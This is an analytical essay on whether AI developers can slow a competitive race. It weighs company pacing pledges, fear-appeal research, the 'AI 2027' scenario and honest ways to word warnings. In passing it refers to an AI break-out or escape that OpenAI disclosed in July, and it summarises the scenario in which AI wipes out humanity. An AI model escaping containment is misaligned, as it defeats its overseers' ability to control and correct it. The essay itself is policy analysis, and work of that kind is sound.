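| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own promise | No |
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | Anthropic, as an experiment | Slightly |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Every frontier developer, if Congress agrees | Yes |

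Someone who says the competitors will never accept binding limits could point out that the first four rows contain none. On 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

However, a delay is much weaker evidence for the claim than a refusal would be. The companies' leaders were asking for a binding limit on their pace, and no company had turned one down. The person most clearly against a limit was the president, so the claim should be about governments, at least for now. The calls for a limit also had only eleven weeks to produce one, under a Congress whose majority party was about to lose its majority.

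Asking for a law is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks, because even a developer that would cheat on a voluntary agreement should want an enforceable one, as in the two-developer games described earlier. The November statements therefore don't show that the companies would hold back if they trusted each other. They do count against the view that the companies like racing and use the trap as an excuse. However, a chief executive who was sure that Congress would do nothing could ask for a law at no risk.

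Praise for voluntary restraint is even weaker evidence that a developer will hold back. In the assurance game, a developer that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races too, so even a developer that intends to race has a reason to persuade its rival to hold back.

### Did anyone slow down?

Some companies did slow down a little. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused training after the July breach and, in late September, halted the release of a new model because of safety concerns. Altman said then that pacing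 "includes sometimes not training a model".

The technology as a whole kept advancing. VandeHei and Allen wrote that models were growing more powerful by the day, and reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the latest encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent.

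Rapid progress doesn't prove that the delays had no effect. Amodei had said in September that progress would still seem fast under his plan, and starting pretraining late affects only the models it produces, months later. To judge the effect, we would need to know how fast the companies would have gone without the delays, and the evidence for that is mostly their own statements.

Anthropic's new 14-day rule is easier to assess. The company says it will wait two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better models. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help and 120 days with the new one's, because the new one makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the company waits *w* days, it works at the old speed for those days and at the new speed after that, so the total time is *w* + (180 − *w*)/1.5 = 120 + *w*/3 days.

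A 14-day wait therefore adds less than five days, and a 90-day wait adds 30. If the new model made research three times as fast, and the next model still took 120 days with its help, the same waits would add about 9 and 60 days. So the rule slows development more as AI does more of the research, which is the situation Amodei is most worried about. At its present length, it slows development very little. A company that adopted a 90-day wait alone would make a serious sacrifice, since even with the smaller speedup it would lose a third of a three-month lead with every new model.

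The delays that did happen are evidence against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice at all. Anthropic delayed for six weeks and still listed its shares on the stock market in November. This roughly fits Mowshowitz's argument about imperfect competition, because a company with some lead and some money has room to be careful. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have withstood a delay of a year.

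### Why did they speak up?

One explanation is that company leaders had wanted a slower pace but thought it hopeless to say so, and that once one of them spoke, the rest could too. The nine hours in September fit this explanation well, and so does the July letter, which let more than a thousand employees see how many of their colleagues and competitors were worried. If a shared belief in inevitability had kept them quiet, this would be good evidence for the fatalism objection.

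But Amodei doesn't fit this explanation, unless he was inventing reasons for a position he privately disliked. In January he argued publicly that a slowdown would fail, and he says that in 2023 he thought one would have been useless then too. The explanation may be truer of the employees, who had less freedom to speak alone.

A second explanation, that the danger had changed what the leaders wanted, fits the dates better. OpenAI disclosed the break-out on 21 July, and the letter appeared a week later. Altman and Amodei both cited the incident, and Amodei also cited the faster progress. But this explanation relies on what the leaders say about their own motives. Also, the letter was about automated research, and its organisers had probably begun collecting names before they heard about the hacking.

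Others think the support required little sacrifice. The media scholar Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that everything in Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic, which would be asking its competitors to adopt practices it already had. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", so by this test it did better than Anthropic. But OpenAI was reportedly raising at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, which made waiting easier.

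Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would work. Bank supervisors can stand up to banks because the government requires banks to let them in and can fine those that misbehave. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. By November Amodei was asking Congress to make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of this objection. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and a firm that only wanted protection from regulators would be unlikely to ask for either.

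Karpf and Sacks both say that the plan helps big companies. Sacks concludes that there should be fewer rules, while Karpf concludes that the government should write stricter ones without letting the industry shape them. Karpf also insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. Someone can reject the inevitability claim and still distrust the people who have recently given it up.

Mowshowitz makes a related criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei says that Anthropic sets an example of safety that its rivals copy, and that this works best when Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz replies that staying ahead also makes rivals hurry, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. A company that believed its own argument for slowing down might therefore give up the lead, which Anthropic has not offered to do.

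### What would happen next on each account

If the leaders held back because they believed nobody else would join them, their support should last even without another accident. OpenAI and Google should also soon match Anthropic's evaluators and its 14-day wait, because both steps are easy for a company that now knows its rivals share its worries.

If the danger changed developers' minds, their delays should be longer after another escape, including at companies that have promised nothing, and shorter after a quiet year. Chinese developers should also become more careful after a serious accident of their own, regardless of what Americans say to them.

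If the leaders' support required little of them, they will keep endorsing principles but find fault with any bill that would hold back a particular model. In that case, we would also expect Anthropic's delays to stop once a rival gets ahead.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 could provide a test. Support for audits alone would be weak evidence, since large companies can afford them and small ones may not be able to. Support for the 60- to 90-day wait would be more informative, because the wait would hurt the leading company most. We would learn a good deal if that company lobbied for the wait and accepted it without an exemption for times when a Chinese rival released something new.

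## How can people be warned of a trap without being discouraged from leaving it?

An analyst may have good reason to expect a race to continue but fear that saying so will stop people from trying to end it. Most of the evidence on how to word such a warning comes from health research, where psychologists have spent decades testing whether frightening people helps.

### Frightening people with and without a remedy

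A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. Some fear appeals include an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends, or that doing it will work. For example, a leaflet that warns smokers about lung cancer is a fear appeal, and a line in it saying that the local clinic has helped hundreds of smokers quit is an efficacy statement.

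In 2000 Kim Witte and Mike Allen pooled the results of earlier experiments. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, they found that fear can change people's behaviour, at least as long as people believe they can protect themselves. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples containing 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw that message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

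The effect was 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement and 0.21 for messages without one, which correspond to about 67% and 58%. Messages without a remedy were therefore about half as effective, but still worked a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the theory that frightening messages backfire when they offer no remedy, and the results contradicted it. This counts against the simplest version of the discouragement claim, in which any alarming message without a remedy makes people give up.

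The doubling comes from comparing different experiments, whose messages may have differed in other ways too. Some experiments tested the efficacy statement directly. In one by Wong and Cappella, with 555 people, a frightening message had almost no effect on intentions without an efficacy statement (−0.01) but a large effect with one (0.81). In a smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, adding the statement made almost no difference.

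Making a warning more frightening seems to have limited value. In 21 samples from experiments that compared at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. A writer who adds a vivid account of human extinction to an already alarming forecast may not persuade anyone else.

Changing what people think is also easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference. A particular appeal can also backfire, even if fear appeals help on average. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Dolores Albarracín,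 one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, advised against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She thought teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on 59,440 people. One was a gloomy message meant to provoke negative emotions, while a comparison group read a literary passage instead. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for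 each page completed.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message or exercise. None of them changed beliefs or policy support much. An exercise that made climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, though average belief was already about 86. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Nothing increased the number of trees people planted, and the gloomy message appeared to reduce it.

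People who read the gloomy message were keener to spread the bad news but planted fewer trees, which looks like what critics of Moloch-style arguments fear. The drop in tree planting may instead be because the message was among the slowest to get through, and people filling in an online survey have limited time. Writing the letter and reading an appeal to work together also took a long time and seemed to reduce tree planting, although neither is especially gloomy.

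When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, some of the harmful effects remained, but five messages now increased tree planting. Two of the five were about other people, one on how social norms are changing and one on how people misjudge each other's views. This fits the evidence that many people cooperate more when they expect others to, but the researchers had not planned the adjusted analysis before the study.

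### From patients to officials

University students made up 145 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed. Messages about health went to 202 of the samples, and only 13 heard one about the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.45. Executives and officials may well react differently, partly because they have advisers to tell them when a warning is exaggerated.

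A smoker can quit alone, but a company caught in a trap can't end the race by holding back alone, so an honest efficacy statement has to name a joint step, such as supporting a law or admitting inspectors. Such a step is often a single act, which may help. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended a lasting habit (0.43 against 0.21). If the same holds for traps, frightening a government into signing an agreement will be easier than frightening a company into restraining itself year after year.

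An official frightened by a rival's AI can also either build faster, as Americans did in response to the missile gap, or seek limits on both sides, as Kennedy did when he warned about the spread of nuclear weapons. Building faster requires nobody else's consent, so it may look more feasible to an official who has heard only about the danger. A warning that doesn't mention limits could therefore frighten officials into making the race worse.

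### The dispute over "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed story about a race to superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a committee votes to slow down, and people go on to settle the solar system.

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that the credentials and research behind an AI scenario gave readers the illusion that its near-term events were "basically inevitable". She compares this to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts the money that makes it win. She also mentions a friend in AI safety who felt discouraged after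 reading the scenario.

*AI 2027* anticipated part of this in a footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. It said that some people present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true, but that it was "emphatically" not doing so. It added, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Huang asked why *AI 2027* put this hope in a footnote instead of showing readers where they could intervene.

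By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that his team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy either, but didn't expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who already understood where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public debate to asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought Kokotajlo was underrating his own influence and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish everything together.

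The footnote is good evidence of what the authors wanted, but not of the scenario's effect on readers. The scenario isn't fatalistic, because its two endings depend on a decision. But as Huang points out, that decision is a committee vote that splits either six to four or four to six, so two people determine humanity's fate. Readers who aren't on such a committee learn little about what they could do.

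Huang was right about the scenario's reach. AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, reports that almost a million people visited the website within weeks. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the eventual readership in the millions, including Vice President Vance. But nothing shows that Vance's fear of pausing came from the scenario, and Huang gives no example of a company or government that sped up because of it.

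The follow-up post also explains, perhaps unintentionally, why a single story can make the future look more certain than its writers think it is. A reader had written a rival scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay superintelligence. The post welcomed this scenario and said that if each such shock had a 30% chance of happening, each would be too unlikely to include in the writers' own story, but at least one would probably happen. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66%. A story made up only of likely events can therefore leave out a likely delay.

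The title of *AI 2027* had a similar problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the decisive speed-up in AI moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. A reader who takes the date from the title will think there is less time than Kokotajlo did, and rivals who think a race is nearly over have less reason to hold back.

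The promised recommendations came out in July 2026, about 15 months after the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces them as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under the plan, the United States and China agree to regulate advanced AI jointly and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he had "kind of been in despair" for a year or two, and that the plan feels like the best hope of doing something good. His despair supports Huang's worry that such forecasts discourage people, although it evidently didn't stop him from working on the problem.

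A remedy may fail if it is published later than the warning. In the earlier game with two developers, a modest promise of compensation was enough to stop a forecast from starting a race, but only if the promise came with the forecast. If it came a year later, each developer would already have seen the other racing and would probably expect that to continue, so the promise might change nothing.

Waiting would have had a drawback too, because readers would have had 15 months less to think about the danger. Publishing the scenario with a page on what would have to change and who could change it, even without a finished plan, could have greatly reduced both drawbacks.

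### Should anyone soften the truth?

Suppose an analyst in the same game wants both developers to hold back, but thinks each has only a 0.5 chance of doing so. The analyst tells one of them that the other's chance is 0.8. If the developer believes this, it expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. At the analyst's actual estimate, it should expect 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, and holding back has a 0.5 chance of leaving it with nothing. The analyst has persuaded it to take a risk that it would have refused if it had known that estimate.

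The lie is tempting because it would come true if both developers believed it. Both would then hold back and get 4 each. But the analyst can't make them both believe it, and they have good reason to check what they hear about a rival. Once one of them discovers the lie, the analyst will find it harder to reassure them later, even with an inspector's report. A government that wrongly expects an agreement may also neglect to prepare for not getting one.

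Softening the truth is open to objection even when it works. Listeners have to decide how to vote, what work to do and which risks to accept, and a speaker who misstates the odds takes part of those decisions away from them. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* reports ethical concerns about health campaigns that deliberately frighten people to persuade them. Deliberately giving people false hope raises much the same concerns.

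Speakers must consider the effects of saying something true. A regulator who discovers that a bank is weak shouldn't call it sound, but can arrange a guarantee for depositors before announcing the problem. If the regulator announces it first and a panic follows, the accuracy of the announcement is no defence. Forecasters of an AI race have a similar responsibility if they can foresee that rivals or investors will act on what they say, and the responsibility grows with their audience. A minor forecaster might answer that one more gloomy article makes no difference, but small contributions can add up to serious harm, as in Jonathan Glover's example of a hundred bandits who each take one bean from every villager's bowl and together leave the villagers with no lunch.

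Honesty and care for the audience conflict less often than they seem to. A forecaster has to state the odds honestly, but can still consider the audience when deciding what else to include in the warning, who hears it first and when. A forecaster who puts the chance of an agreement by 2030 at 10% should say 10%, and can add what would raise it.

The hardest case is when an analyst sees no way out. Saying so may well discourage people, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. The analyst can help a little by being accurate and saying "I know of no remedy" rather than "there is no remedy". The weaker claim is usually all the evidence supports, and it gives other people a reason to keep looking.

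### One sentence rewritten

A typical fatalistic sentence about AI might read: "Nobody can stop the race to superintelligence, because if America slows down, China won't." A diagnosis of the same situation could read:

> American and Chinese developers will have a reason to cut corners on safety as long as each fears the other could secretly overtake it during a pause. Their governments could largely remove that reason by letting inspectors from both countries track advanced chips and monitor the data centres that use them.

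Each part of this version could turn out to be wrong, so people can argue about it and look for evidence:

| Part | What the new version says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Whoever pauses may fall behind | Coming first brings no real advantage |
| Condition | Neither side can check on the other | Both keep racing even with reliable inspections |
| Change | Inspectors track chips and monitor data centres | A small hidden stock of chips is enough to win |
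| Who can act | The two governments | Other countries can supply the chips |

The proposed change comes from the AI Futures Project's plan. The organization estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. Both figures are guesses about inspections that nobody has carried out. If hidden chips could give a country that advantage in two years, the remedy would fail and the sentence would need a different remedy.

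In terms of the four kinds of statement about a trap, the rewritten version replaces fatalism with a tendency and a way to weaken it. It doesn't imply that the governments will agree. A writer who thinks they won't should add that President Trump said in September 2026 that he didn't want to do anything because America was leading. This is discouraging, but readers learn whose mind would have to change.

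A headline writer would want something shorter, such as "The race will go on until Washington and Beijing can inspect each other's data centres." Readers are less likely to forget the condition when it is part of the main point. But this is also a stronger claim than the longer version, since a serious accident might stop the race first.

Either version might discourage people less than the original, but this is still a guess. If the difference were as large as the one between fear appeals with and without a remedy (0.22), an experiment with about 650 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Both groups should read texts of the same length, and the researchers should measure both what people say they believe and whether they do something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator.
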